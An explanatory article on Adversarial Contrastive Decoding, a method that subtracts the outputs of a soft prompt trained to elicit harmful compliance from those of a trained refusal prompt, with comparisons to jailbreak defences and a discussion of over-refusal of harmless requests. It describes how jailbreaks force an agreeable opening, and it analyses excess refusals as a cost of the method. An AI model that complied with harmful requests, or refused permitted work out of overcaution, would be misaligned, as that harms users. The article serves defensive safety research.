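# Adversarial Contrastive Decoding: safer language-model outputs from two opposing soft prompts

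## What is Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, and how does it relate to contrastive decoding?

Adversarial Contrastive Decoding (ACD) makes a language model answer fewer harmful requests without changing its weights. It trains two short prompts in advance, one that pushes the model to refuse harmful requests and one that pushes it to comply with them. At every step of a response, ACD runs the model with each prompt and subtracts a fraction of the next-word scores under the complying prompt from the scores under the refusing prompt.

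*Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method as a lightweight alternative or supplement to safety training. The method needs an open-weight model, one whose weights the user can download and run, because training the prompts requires computing gradients through the model.

### Tokens, prompts and safety training

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks a token to add to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding, the rule that Zhao and colleagues used in their experiments, always picks the token with the highest score. Other rules pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Every method described below alters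 the logits in some way before applying the decoding rule.

Developers also steer a model through the system prompt, which is text they place before the user's message. A widely used system prompt for Meta's Llama 2 first describes the model as "a helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and then forbids harmful content. A system prompt takes almost no work to add, but the model may not follow it.

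Developers train models further to make their refusals more dependable. They can fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with safe answers, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then train the language model to score well with it. This takes costly human labels and a lot of computing. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, add that the training is unstable and that the balance it achieves between helpfulness and harmlessness is fragile. Zhao and colleagues note that fine-tuning a safety-trained model for an unrelated task can erode its refusals, and the developer then has to repeat the safety training. A method that works during decoding leaves the weights unchanged but needs extra computation for every response.

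### What each method subtracts from what

The practice of subtracting an undesirable model's scores is older than the name "contrastive decoding". Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to keep the language model GPT-2 from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on toxic internet comments (the "anti-expert") and another on non-toxic comments (the "expert"), and added the difference between the two to the main model's logits:

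new logits = main + α × (expert − anti-expert)

A token therefore becomes less likely if the toxic copy gives it a higher probability than the clean copy does. Fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments, which took about three minutes on one GPU, was enough to cut toxicity substantially.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, gave the technique its name, and they were not concerned with safety at all. Their problem was dull or wandering prose. A model that always picks the likeliest continuation tends to repeat itself, and one that samples at random tends to drift off the topic. Small models have these faults more badly than large ones, so Li and colleagues took a large model as expert, a small one from the same family as "amateur" (13 billion parameters against 125 million, in one pairing), and scored each candidate token by

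score = log p(token | expert) − log p(token | amateur)

In the running example for contrastive decoding, the large model favors repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu" and gives the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1. Contrastive decoding lowers the scores of the repetitions because the amateur model also favors them, so "1961" scores highest.

Taken alone, the subtraction goes wrong in two ways. It can reward nonsense: the token "NetMessage" has a probability of about 3 in a billion under the expert, yet the amateur rates it so much lower still that it gets the highest score of all. It can also punish the obvious. Once the model has written "unic", both models give the ending of "unicorn" a probability near 0.99, the two terms cancel, and the right answer scores almost zero. Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility constraint, a filter that drops unlikely tokens before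 the subtraction applies. A token survives only if

p(token | expert) ≥ 0.1 × p(likeliest token | expert)

"NetMessage" fails this test. In the "unicorn" case, no other candidate has a probability close to a tenth of 0.99, so the right ending is the only one left and is chosen whatever its score. Li and colleagues use α for the threshold of 0.1, but in the ACD papers α is the contrastive coefficient, the weight given to the subtracted scores.

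Running two models is inconvenient, and a suitable amateur model may not exist. In *Instructive Decoding*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) avoided the need for a second model by running one model twice, once with the real instruction and once with a spoiled one, and subtracting a fraction of the second run's logits from the first's. They spoiled the instruction by cutting and shuffling its words, replacing it with random words, leaving it out, or substituting an "opposite" instruction such as "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked." On 119 kinds of task that the models had not seen in training, the opposite instruction gave the best overall result for every model in their main comparison. The gains were modest. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the Rouge-L score, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 45.4 to 46.7, while simply omitting the instruction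 raised it to 46.4.

Kim and colleagues also report a pattern across their variants that mattered more for later work. Instructions that do more damage to the output when the model follows them tend to help more when the scores the model produces under them are subtracted. If that holds for safety too, the prompt to look for is one that makes the model behave as badly as possible.

Zhong and colleagues carried the idea over to safety under the name ROSE. They kept a normal safety-minded system prompt for the main run and wrote a "reverse" prompt for the other, then computed

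new logits = logits(safe prompt) − α × logits(reverse prompt)

Zhong and colleagues compared reverse prompts made of random words, prompts with key words swapped for their opposites, and prompts rewritten by hand or by ChatGPT into fluent text. The fluent rewrites generally worked best. ROSE needs no training or second model, and they measured gains even on models that had already gone through RLHF. Its weakness is that someone has to find a good reverse prompt, and the results depend on the wording.

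The published algorithms for ROSE and Instructive Decoding omit the plausibility constraint, but subtracting at partial weight reduces the risk. Li and colleagues subtract the amateur's log-probabilities at full weight. At half weight, "NetMessage" in their example would score about −4.5 and "1961" at least −2.3, so the nonsense token would lose without any filter. When both runs assign identical probabilities, the top token keeps half its lead, so greedy decoding still picks it. However, a token can overtake a sensible one if the subtracted run gives it a low enough probability.

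Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, went back to two models, with jailbreaks in mind: inputs written to make a safety-trained model produce what it would otherwise refuse. They noticed that under such an attack "Sure" may dominate the first position while openings of a refusal, such as "Sorry", remain among the likeliest tokens. The refusal is within reach and needs a push. To supply it, they collected 36 harmful queries, let the model answer them, used GPT-4 to keep only the answers that refused, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on those. During decoding they combine the two models' probabilities as

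new probability = original + α × (safer copy − original)

and rescale the result, considering only tokens that rank high in both models. With α above 1, the original model's probabilities enter with a minus sign, so here the ordinary model plays the part of the amateur. Xu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first few tokens of a response. Applying it throughout could make the model too cautious with harmless requests and slow it down, and earlier work on jailbreaks had found that an attacker mainly needs to force an agreeable opening. Zhao and colleagues object that SafeDecoding requires a model with a high level of safety to begin with. The objection seems fair, since the safer copy learns from the model's own refusals and a model that hardly ever refuses provides few of them.

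### What ACD changes

Like ROSE, ACD uses one model, two prompts and a weighted subtraction, but it learns both prompts instead of using handwritten ones. Zhao and colleagues call the refusing prompt the Safeguarding Prompt (SP) and the complying prompt the Adversarial Prompt (AP), and they train both in a stage called Opposite Prompt Optimization (OPO). Building on Kim and colleagues' pattern, they reason that a handwritten reverse prompt brings out only some of a model's harmful tendencies, and that a trained one should bring out more for the subtraction to remove. Training the SP in the opposite direction widens the gap between the two prompts' outputs further.

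ACD learns soft prompts, which are sequences of trainable vectors placed before the user's text. A model represents every token as a vector, called its embedding. An ordinary prompt can use only the embeddings of existing tokens, while the vectors in a soft prompt can correspond to no word. ACD uses the version developed in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), which freezes the model's weights and trains only the added vectors. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trainable numbers. At that model size, soft prompts did as well as retraining the whole model on a standard set of language-understanding tests, but in smaller models they did worse than retraining. Lester and colleagues could make little sense of the learned vectors, so a soft prompt, unlike a system prompt, is hard to check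 by reading it.

Before ACD, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) had already trained a soft prompt for safety in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. To learn why handwritten safety prompts work, they examined the internal representations of eight models. They found that harmful and harmless queries were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and that adding one did little to separate them further. Instead, the prompt shifted both kinds of query in a direction associated with refusal, so it also increased refusals of harmless queries. With its own standard safety prompt, Llama 2's chat model refused 21% of the harmless queries at least once in 20 tries, up from 4% without the prompt. The effectiveness of handwritten prompts also varied considerably between models. A short safety prompt that worked well on most of the eight still left one Mistral model complying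 at least once with 55% of the harmful queries.

Directed Representation Optimization starts from a handwritten safety prompt and trains its embeddings so that the model's representations of harmful queries move along the refusal direction and those of harmless queries move against it. Zhao and colleagues credit this work and Lester's, and they follow Directed Representation Optimization's procedure for generating 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries as training material. Unlike that method, they train on the text of responses instead of internal representations, and they add a second, adversarial prompt for the subtraction.

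ACD still requires handwritten prompts, whose embeddings are the starting point for both soft prompts. The soft prompts also belong to a particular model, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how well they work when that model changes. This matters because ACD is meant partly to spare developers from repeating safety training after each fine-tuning. Retraining the prompts would at least be quick, at under three minutes per model by their account. The extra computation during use is harder to avoid, because ACD, like Instructive Decoding and ROSE, has to process two inputs for every response.

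### Publication and later methods

Zhao and colleagues posted their preprint in June 2024 and revised it in December 2025, with a new title and a new order of authors. The paper appeared on 14 March 2026 in the proceedings of the artificial-intelligence conference AAAI, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*. Xiaoyun Zhang and Zhengyue Zhao are equal contributors to the published paper, which omits four of the preprint's eight authors and adds two new ones. Both versions present the same method and the same main table of safety results. Zhang and colleagues added comparisons with SafeDecoding and other defences, and moved the detailed discussion of jailbreaks to an appendix of the extended version.

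Other groups have since contrasted pairs of prompts for purposes beyond safety, and they obtain the prompts differently. *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2024; published at NAACL in April 2025) was inspired by Li and colleagues' contrastive decoding. Its method, MCA, builds one pair of prompts for each goal, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A reward model scores many sampled responses, and GPT-4 uses the best and worst of them to write an instruction to encourage each kind. The prompts are ordinary text, and MCA keeps the plausibility constraint. *PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also needs no training. It uses a pair of plain-language instructions for each behaviour, for example to answer from a supplied document or to answer from memory. Bi and colleagues found that the positive instruction alone often raises the desired token's score without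 making it the highest. In one case, a document stated that the official language of France is English, but "English" still scored 0.516 logits below "French", so greedy decoding would choose "French". Subtracting the scores produced under the negative instruction is meant to move the desired token into first place in such cases.

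## How are the two prompts trained, and how do they change the next token?

ACD trains both soft prompts on the same set of refusals and compliant responses, all written by language models. One set works for both because the AP should make a response less likely whenever the SP should make it more likely.

### The anchor dataset

Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions. They gave each one three times to Llama-2-uncensored-7b, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on instructions without safety examples. They used a handwritten safe prompt once, a handwritten opposite prompt once, and no system prompt once. They call the resulting 600 instruction-response pairs the anchor dataset.

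The training responses come from an uncensored model because its responses to unsafe instructions are fairly evenly split between refusals and answers, and the training needs both. A model with strong safety training would have supplied few harmful answers.

ChatGPT then labelled each response "accepted" if it gave a specific answer or suggestion and "refused" if it declined the request. This sorts the data into three groups: refusals of unsafe instructions, answers to unsafe instructions, and the 300 responses to safe instructions. The labels record whether the model cooperated, which is not quite the same as whether it did harm. If the model answered an unsafe request with harmless suggestions, the response would probably still count as accepted, and the SP would learn to avoid it.

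### Training the prompts

The SP starts as the Llama 2 system prompt quoted earlier. For the AP, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of that prompt's safe words with their opposites, so that it describes the model as "helpless, threatful and harmful", and added an order to follow every instruction. Training then adjusts the embeddings of both texts, so each soft prompt has as many vectors as its original text had tokens.

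In each training step, the vectors go in front of an instruction from the anchor dataset, and the frozen model computes how probable it finds each token of the recorded response, given the tokens before it. A loss function turns those probabilities into a penalty, and the optimizer changes the vectors to reduce it. For the SP, the loss has three parts:

L_SP = L_p + L_n + L_r

L_p = −mean of log P(token), over refusals of unsafe instructions

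L_n = −mean of log(1 − P(token)), over answers to unsafe instructions

L_r = −mean of log P(token), over responses to safe instructions

L_p is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of language-model training, which is large when the model gives a wanted token a low probability. A token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Reducing L_p makes the recorded refusals more likely. L_n is an unlikelihood loss, which is large when the model gives a high probability to a token from an unwanted answer. Such a token adds 2.30 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 at 0.1, so reducing L_n makes the recorded harmful answers less likely. L_r is another cross-entropy loss, which keeps the model answering safe instructions normally. Without it, an SP that made the model refuse everything could still achieve low values of L_p and L_n.

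The AP's loss has the same form, with the first two groups swapped. Cross-entropy applies to the harmful answers and unlikelihood to the refusals, so the AP learns to make the model answer harmful requests. The loss keeps L_r, computed with the AP in front of the instruction. Zhang and colleagues say only that L_r is there to keep performance balanced, but it also trains both prompts towards the same responses to safe instructions. Where the two runs agree, subtracting one from the other does not change which token ranks highest.

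Training uses the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and weights the three parts to account for the groups' different sizes. With batches of 16 pairs and 5 passes through the data, each prompt gets about 190 updates, and the whole procedure takes only several minutes of GPU time per model. Zhang and colleagues compare ACD with other "training-free" methods, but ACD is training-free only in the sense that the model's own weights stay fixed. The prompts still have to be optimized once for each model.

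### From two sets of logits to one token

At each step of a response, ACD picks the next token from the combined logits

logit_ACD = logit_S − α × logit_A

where logit_S comes from the run with the SP, logit_A from the run with the AP, and the contrastive coefficient α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The chosen token then joins both inputs, as in the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues published for ROSE. Both runs thus always continue the same response. Once a refusal has begun, the AP run has to continue a refusal, and since its training penalized every token of the recorded refusals, it should keep giving the refusal's next words low scores.

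The formula is easier to follow in terms of probabilities. At any given step, a token's logit equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Such constants do not affect the ranking, and softmax removes them. The combined logit is therefore log p_S − α log p_A, up to a constant, and a token's final probability is proportional to

score = p_S / p_A^α

With α = 0.5, this means dividing the token's probability under the SP by the square root of its probability under the AP.

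Suppose that a user asks for a threatening letter. These numbers are invented for illustration. Under the SP, the model gives "Dear", which would open the letter, a probability of 0.55, and "I", which would open a refusal, 0.40. Greedy decoding with the SP alone would write the letter. Under the AP, "Dear" has a probability of 0.90 and "I" only 0.04. The scores are then

"Dear": 0.55 / √0.90 = 0.58

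"I": 0.40 / √0.04 = 2.0

and the model begins to refuse. The refusal wins mainly because the AP makes it so unlikely. Suppose that a weaker, handwritten opposite prompt gave "Dear" 0.60 and "I" 0.35. The scores would be 0.71 and 0.68, and the model would write the letter after all. This is the case for training the AP instead of writing it by hand.

For a harmless request, the two runs should roughly agree. If they agree exactly, a token with probability p gets a score of p^(1−α), so greedy decoding still picks the same token, but the gaps between tokens narrow. At α = 0.5, a token that was 16 times as likely as another becomes only 4 times as likely. If a user samples tokens at random, ACD would therefore make ordinary answers noticeably more erratic unless the user compensated for it. The experiments do not test this because they used greedy decoding throughout.

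### The missing plausibility constraint

As with "NetMessage" in contrastive decoding, division by a very small number can give a high score to a token that makes no sense. Add to the example a junk token with a probability of 0.0001 under the SP and 10⁻¹⁰ under the AP. It scores 0.0001 / √10⁻¹⁰ = 10, five times as much as the refusal. How serious this is depends on α:

| α | "Dear" | "I" | Junk token | Greedy choice |
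|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SP alone) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.0001 | "Dear" |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.03 | "I" |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 2.0 | 10 | junk |
| 1 | 0.61 | 10 | 1,000,000 | junk |

The plausibility constraint that Li and colleagues added to contrastive decoding would prevent this. Under their threshold, a token would need a probability of at least 0.055 under the SP (a tenth of the 0.55 for "Dear"), which would exclude the junk token and leave "I" with the highest score. Neither the preprint nor the published paper includes such a filter in its equation. The experiments probably ran without one, since the preprint's implementation details mention only greedy decoding and the value of α, but the published paper names no code repository that could confirm this.

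This example is extreme. To beat the refusal at α = 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.0001 under the SP must have a probability below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ under the AP, which is 40,000 times lower. The training losses do not directly reward gaps that large, since lowering an unwanted token's probability from 1% to zero reduces its unlikelihood penalty by only 0.01. But they do not prevent such gaps, because junk tokens appear in none of the recorded responses and their probabilities under each prompt are a by-product of training. The sample responses in the preprint are mostly fluent, with an occasional wrong word. For example, one advises that physical touch belongs only in a "consensus relationship", though it is impossible to tell from the sample whether the subtraction caused that error.

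A filter could also block refusals. Suppose the SP gives "Dear", which starts the letter, a probability of 0.95 and "I", which starts a refusal, 0.04, while the AP gives them 0.99 and 0.0001. Without a filter, "I" scores 4.0 and "Dear" 0.95, so the model refuses. With Li and colleagues' threshold, "I" falls short of the required 0.095, and the model writes the letter. The filter would block some of the refusals ACD is meant to produce, so a lower threshold might suit safety better than theirs, which was chosen for fluent prose. Testing ACD with and without the filter, on both harmful and harmless requests, would show how much the filter helps or hurts.

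### How much each prompt contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested the prompts separately by replacing one or the other with a handwritten prompt or with none. They used Llama-2-uncensored-7b and Llama-3-uncensored-8b, with 100 harmful requests from each of three collections: AdvBench, Malicious Instruct and HarmfulQA. The table gives the harmless rate (HLR), the share of responses that ChatGPT, as judge, labelled harmless. In each row, the second prompt's logits are subtracted from the first's. "Safe" and "opposite" are the handwritten prompts, and "null" means no system prompt. The last row, which uses only handwritten prompts, comes from the paper's main comparison.

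| Prompts | Llama 2: AdvBench | Llama 2: Malicious | Llama 2: HarmfulQA | Llama 3: AdvBench | Llama 3: Malicious | Llama 3: HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP − AP (ACD) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SP − opposite | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SP − null | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| safe − AP | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| null − AP | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
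| safe − opposite | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Full ACD has the highest score in every column. The trained AP contributes to this on Llama 2, where using it instead of the handwritten opposite prompt adds 5 to 9 points. On Llama 3 it adds 1 to 3 points, which is 1 to 3 responses out of 100 and could easily be chance.

The SP seems to matter more than the AP. With the AP in place, replacing the handwritten safe prompt with the SP adds 8 to 14 points on Llama 2 and 3 to 16 on Llama 3. Averages over the three collections support the same conclusion. On Llama 3, the handwritten pair scores 0.86, training only the AP raises this to 0.90, training only the SP raises it to 0.98, and training both raises it to 0.99. On Llama 2, the corresponding scores are 0.82, 0.84, 0.88 and 0.95, so training both prompts adds more than the sum of their separate gains. HarmfulQA with Llama 2 is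 an exception, because the handwritten pair scores 0.94 and replacing only one of its prompts with a trained one lowers the score.

Zhang and colleagues attribute ACD's advantage to the strong contrast between the two trained prompts. The Llama 2 results fit that explanation, but on Llama 3, subtracting a run with no system prompt works nearly as well as subtracting one with the AP. This suggests that most of the benefit on Llama 3 comes from a better safety prompt. Zhang and colleagues do report that the SP alone is safer than the handwritten safe prompt, and that the AP alone brings out more harmful responses than the handwritten opposite prompt.

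In the null − AP row, the harmless rate stays between 0.10 and 0.23, so subtracting a strongly harmful distribution is not enough to make these models safe when the main run has no safe prompt. Zhang and colleagues explain that an uncensored model behaves unsafely under both inputs, which leaves little contrast between them. For example, in the probability form, if the model with no system prompt gives "Dear" 0.95 and "I" 0.01, and the AP gives them 0.99 and 0.005, the scores are 0.95 and 0.14, and "Dear" still ranks first. The SP must first raise the probability of a refusal in the main run before the subtraction can lift it further.

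### The coefficient and the training data

On both models, the harmless rate rises and then falls as α increases. When α is small, the subtraction removes too little of what the AP brings out. Zhang and colleagues argue that a large α suppresses good tokens, because these are often likely under both prompts. If both prompts give a token the same probability p, its score is p^(1−α), so as α approaches 1, the scores become nearly equal and small differences between the two prompts' probabilities determine which token is chosen. Junk tokens also gain most at high α, as in the worked example, but we can't tell from the published curves whether they contributed to the fall. Zhang and colleagues recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5 and note that Instructive Decoding and ROSE show the same rise and fall.

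The researchers tested α on collections that also appear in their main results, so the value they chose may work slightly better on those collections than on others. This risk is probably small, because they used one value for all seven models in the main comparison, and the α experiment did not include five of those models or two of the five collections.

A further experiment in the preprint tested whether the soft prompts merely learn one model's way of phrasing refusals. The researchers collected the anchor responses from three models in turn, the two uncensored Llamas and Guanaco-7b, and trained new prompts for both Llamas on each set:

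| Source of the anchor responses | Llama 2: AdvBench | Llama 2: Malicious | Llama 2: HarmfulQA | Llama 3: AdvBench | Llama 3: Malicious | Llama 3: HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored-7b | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8b | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Guanaco-7b | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Every result is 0.90 or higher, so a developer can reuse one model's responses to train prompts for another. The preprint concludes that the prompts capture a general tendency to refuse or accept. That is plausible, but the experiment varied only the responses, so it does not show that 200 different instructions would work as well, or that a soft prompt trained for one model would work in another. The experiment also shows roughly how much the results vary for reasons unrelated to the method. On Llama 2, changing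 the source of the responses shifted the harmless rate by up to 7 points, about as much as the trained AP gains over the handwritten opposite prompt.

### Computing cost and access

Processing two inputs roughly doubles the computation for every token. A server can run them in parallel to limit the delay, but it has to keep the intermediate results of both runs in memory. The original contrastive decoding adds much less overhead because its second model can be about a hundredth of the size of the first, and Li and colleagues report very little added running time. A user without the computing resources for the second run could keep only the SP, which amounts to setting α to zero and takes no more computation than an ordinary system prompt of the same length.

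The method also needs more access to the model than a chat service normally gives. Even after training, the soft prompts have to enter the model as vectors, since no text corresponds to them, and the subtraction needs the logits of the whole vocabulary at every step. ROSE also needs the logits, but both of its prompts can be sent as ordinary text. If a model is available only through a text-only interface, only the company running it could add ACD.

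## Does it reduce harmful answers, and does it refuse harmless requests?

ACD greatly reduces harmful answers to direct requests in models with little safety training, but makes little difference in models that already refuse most such requests. Much less is known about whether it makes models refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues checked that models could still do ordinary tasks, but neither the 2024 preprint nor the main text of the AAAI paper reports a test on the harmless requests most likely to be wrongly refused, those that resemble harmful ones.

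### Results on harmful requests

The main experiment used seven models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including the two uncensored Llamas. Zhang and colleagues describe Bloom-7b and two sizes of Guanaco as weakly aligned, and Vicuna-13b and Mistral-7b-Instruct as strongly aligned. Each model responded to 100 harmful requests from each of five collections: AdvBench, Malicious Instruct, HarmfulQA, DangerousQA and Beaver Test. ChatGPT then judged whether each response was harmful.

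The table gives each model's average harmless rate over the five collections. "Safe prompt" means ordinary decoding with the handwritten Llama 2 system prompt. The next two columns show two versions of Instructive Decoding. One subtracts a run with no system prompt ("null"), and the other subtracts a run with the handwritten opposite prompt.

| Model | Safe prompt | Null | Opposite | ACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
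| Llama-2-uncensored-7b | 0.504 | 0.862 | 0.844 | 0.922 |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8b | 0.720 | 0.912 | 0.856 | 0.986 |
| Bloom-7b | 0.416 | 0.602 | 0.562 | 0.756 |
| Guanaco-7b | 0.726 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.922 |
| Guanaco-13b | 0.786 | 0.852 | 0.886 | 0.940 |
| Vicuna-13b | 0.922 | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct | 0.924 | 0.958 | 0.960 | 0.972 |
| Average | 0.714 | 0.854 | 0.844 | 0.924 |

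On average, ACD scores 21 points higher than the safe prompt and 7 points higher than the better version of Instructive Decoding. Subtraction with handwritten prompts therefore achieves two thirds of ACD's gain over the safe prompt without any training.

ACD reduces harmful responses most in the weakly aligned models. On the 500 requests, the uncensored Llama 2 gave 248 harmful responses with the safe prompt and 39 with ACD. Mistral's count fell from 38 to 14, and Vicuna's from 39 to 14. For Vicuna, though, training the prompts brought no measurable benefit, because the handwritten opposite prompt also gave 14 and the null version gave 12.

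The gain also depends on the requests. On HarmfulQA, the average score over the seven models rises from 0.609 with the safe prompt to 0.961 with ACD. On Beaver Test, it rises only from 0.806 to 0.871, and the null version of Instructive Decoding reaches 0.833. Across the 35 combinations of model and request collection, ACD scores higher than both versions of Instructive Decoding in 24, ties with the better one in 2, and falls 1 to 3 points short of it in 9.

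A score from 100 requests has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points if it is near 0.9, and about 10 points if it is near 0.5. Averages over 500 requests are more precise, with a margin of about 2.4 points for a score of 0.92. ACD's 6-point lead over the null version on Llama 2 is too large to be explained by the choice of requests, but its 1-point lead over the opposite version on Mistral could be. These margins don't account for the judge's mistakes or variation between training runs.

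The results table contains several errors, which the AAAI paper repeats. It lists Bloom's AdvBench score with the safe prompt as 0.29, but Bloom's average over the five collections and the AdvBench average over the seven models both imply 0.49. If 0.49 is right, ACD improved that score by 18 points instead of 38, and both versions of Instructive Decoding, at 0.38 and 0.41, made Bloom less safe on AdvBench. The opposite version's average on Malicious Instruct is listed as 0.894, but the individual scores average 0.849. The stated gains over Instructive Decoding should be 6.0 points instead of 8.0 for Llama 2, and 5.4 instead of 6.6 for Guanaco-13b. None of these errors changes the overall averages by more than a point.

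### Comparison with other defences

The AAAI paper adds SafeDecoding and three other defences to the comparison, tested on the two uncensored Llamas. In-Context Defense puts example refusals into the prompt, Self-Reminder adds text reminding the model to behave responsibly, and Safety Tuning fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with safe answers. The table gives the harmless rate on each collection.

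| Method | Llama 2: AdvBench | Llama 2: Malicious | Llama 2: HarmfulQA | Llama 3: AdvBench | Llama 3: Malicious | Llama 3: HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In-Context Defense | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Self-Reminder | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Safety Tuning | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
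| SafeDecoding | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

ACD has the highest score in every column. Its lead is large on Llama 2, where it averages 0.95 and Safety Tuning, the closest of the four, averages 0.84. On Llama 3, ACD averages 0.99 and Safety Tuning 0.94.

The test puts SafeDecoding at a disadvantage because it needs a fairly safe model to start from. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that SafeDecoding does very well against jailbreaks, its intended use. The result supports choosing ACD for an uncensored model, but it provides little evidence about which method is better for a model that already refuses reliably.

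A separate test covered two such models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8b-Instruct, both trained with RLHF. With the safe prompt, they already scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on AdvBench, Malicious Instruct and HarmfulQA. With ACD, all six scores were 1.00. Four of them had already been 1.00, although Zhang and colleagues describe a consistent increase across all benchmarks. The total improvement was three responses out of 600, and ACD required about twice the computation.

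All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and none has more than 13 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how much ACD would help larger or newer open-weight models. The uncensored Llamas are still a useful test case because anyone can fine-tune a model without safety examples.

### What the harmless rate leaves out

The judge labelled each response harmful or not harmful, and was instructed to count refusals of harmful requests as harmless. A clear refusal, a useful answer that avoids the harm, an evasive remark and a string of nonsense can therefore all receive the same score. This matters for ACD because the subtraction can favour junk tokens, and a response ruined by them would probably count as a success.

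The sample responses in the preprint are readable, but some are odd. When a user asks for a letter inciting violence, the uncensored Llama 2 with ACD refuses because such a letter is "illegal and socially unbiased". The model probably copied the phrase "socially unbiased" from the safe system prompt, which asks for responses of that kind, but used it as a criticism. The uncensored Llama 3 answers a request about tricking people out of their passwords with "I apologize but I am programmed to always provide socially acceptable responses." Both replies are harmless but give the user little information.

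Bloom's results are harder to interpret because the preprint links to the plain pretrained version of the model, which was not trained to follow instructions. Such a model often continues a request with loosely related text instead of answering it, and a judge may well call that text harmless. The rise in Bloom's score from 0.416 to 0.756 could therefore come from greater safety or from more failures to answer. Counting refusals, safe answers and incoherent responses separately would show which.

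### Results on ordinary requests

A model that refused every request would have a harmless rate of 1.00, so a high score means little unless the model also answers harmless requests. L_r, the loss term for safe instructions, is meant to ensure that it does, but it uses only 100 such instructions, and Zhao and colleagues do not say how closely any of them resemble harmful ones. If few do, training with L_r mainly prepares the model to answer plainly harmless requests, and the model may still refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

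To measure the effect on general ability, Zhao and colleagues sampled 100 instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday tasks, and 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They used ChatGPT to compare each AlpacaEval response with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and one from GPT-4. They used GPT-4 to judge whether the TruthfulQA answers were true. The table shows the change from the safe prompt to ACD.

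| Model | Wins against text-davinci-003 | Wins against GPT-4 | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-uncensored-7b | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.53 |
| Llama-3-uncensored-8b | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.12 → 0.14 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
| Guanaco-7b | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.29 → 0.26 | 0.47 → 0.45 |

The two Llama models show no loss in quality. Guanaco-7b does worse on all three measures, including a 7-point fall against text-davinci-003. With only 100 instructions, both that fall and Llama 2's 7-point gain against GPT-4 could be chance. These results rule out a collapse in quality but not a modest loss. If ACD made a model refuse an extra 5% of ordinary requests, its win rate against text-davinci-003 would fall by at most 4 or 5 points, which could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

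The comparison also uses a baseline model that already has the handwritten safe prompt, so the difference doesn't include harmless requests that this prompt causes the model to refuse. Zheng and colleagues found that such prompts do cause these refusals, so the full increase, measured against a model with no safety prompt, may be larger.

The preprint also shows responses to two harmless requests, one for help with handwriting and one about why chameleons change colour. With ACD, both Llama models answer them properly, apart from a strange tip to check one's handwriting in a mirror. But neither request touches on a sensitive subject, so the responses don't show whether the models would refuse harmless questions about medicines or weapons.

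### Requests that only look harmful

Over-refusal mostly affects harmless requests that share words or subjects with harmful ones. For example, a model may refuse to answer "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", which is about a video game. Collections of everyday tasks contain few such requests, so researchers have built datasets to test for over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types, along with unsafe prompts for comparison. OR-Bench is much larger. *Can we prompt our way to safety*, a LessWrong post comparing system prompts, uses three parts of OR-Bench: a general set of safe requests, a harder set of safe requests, and a set of toxic requests that a model should refuse. Testing both safe and toxic requests matters because a model could do well on the toxic ones by refusing everything, or on the safe ones by answering everything.

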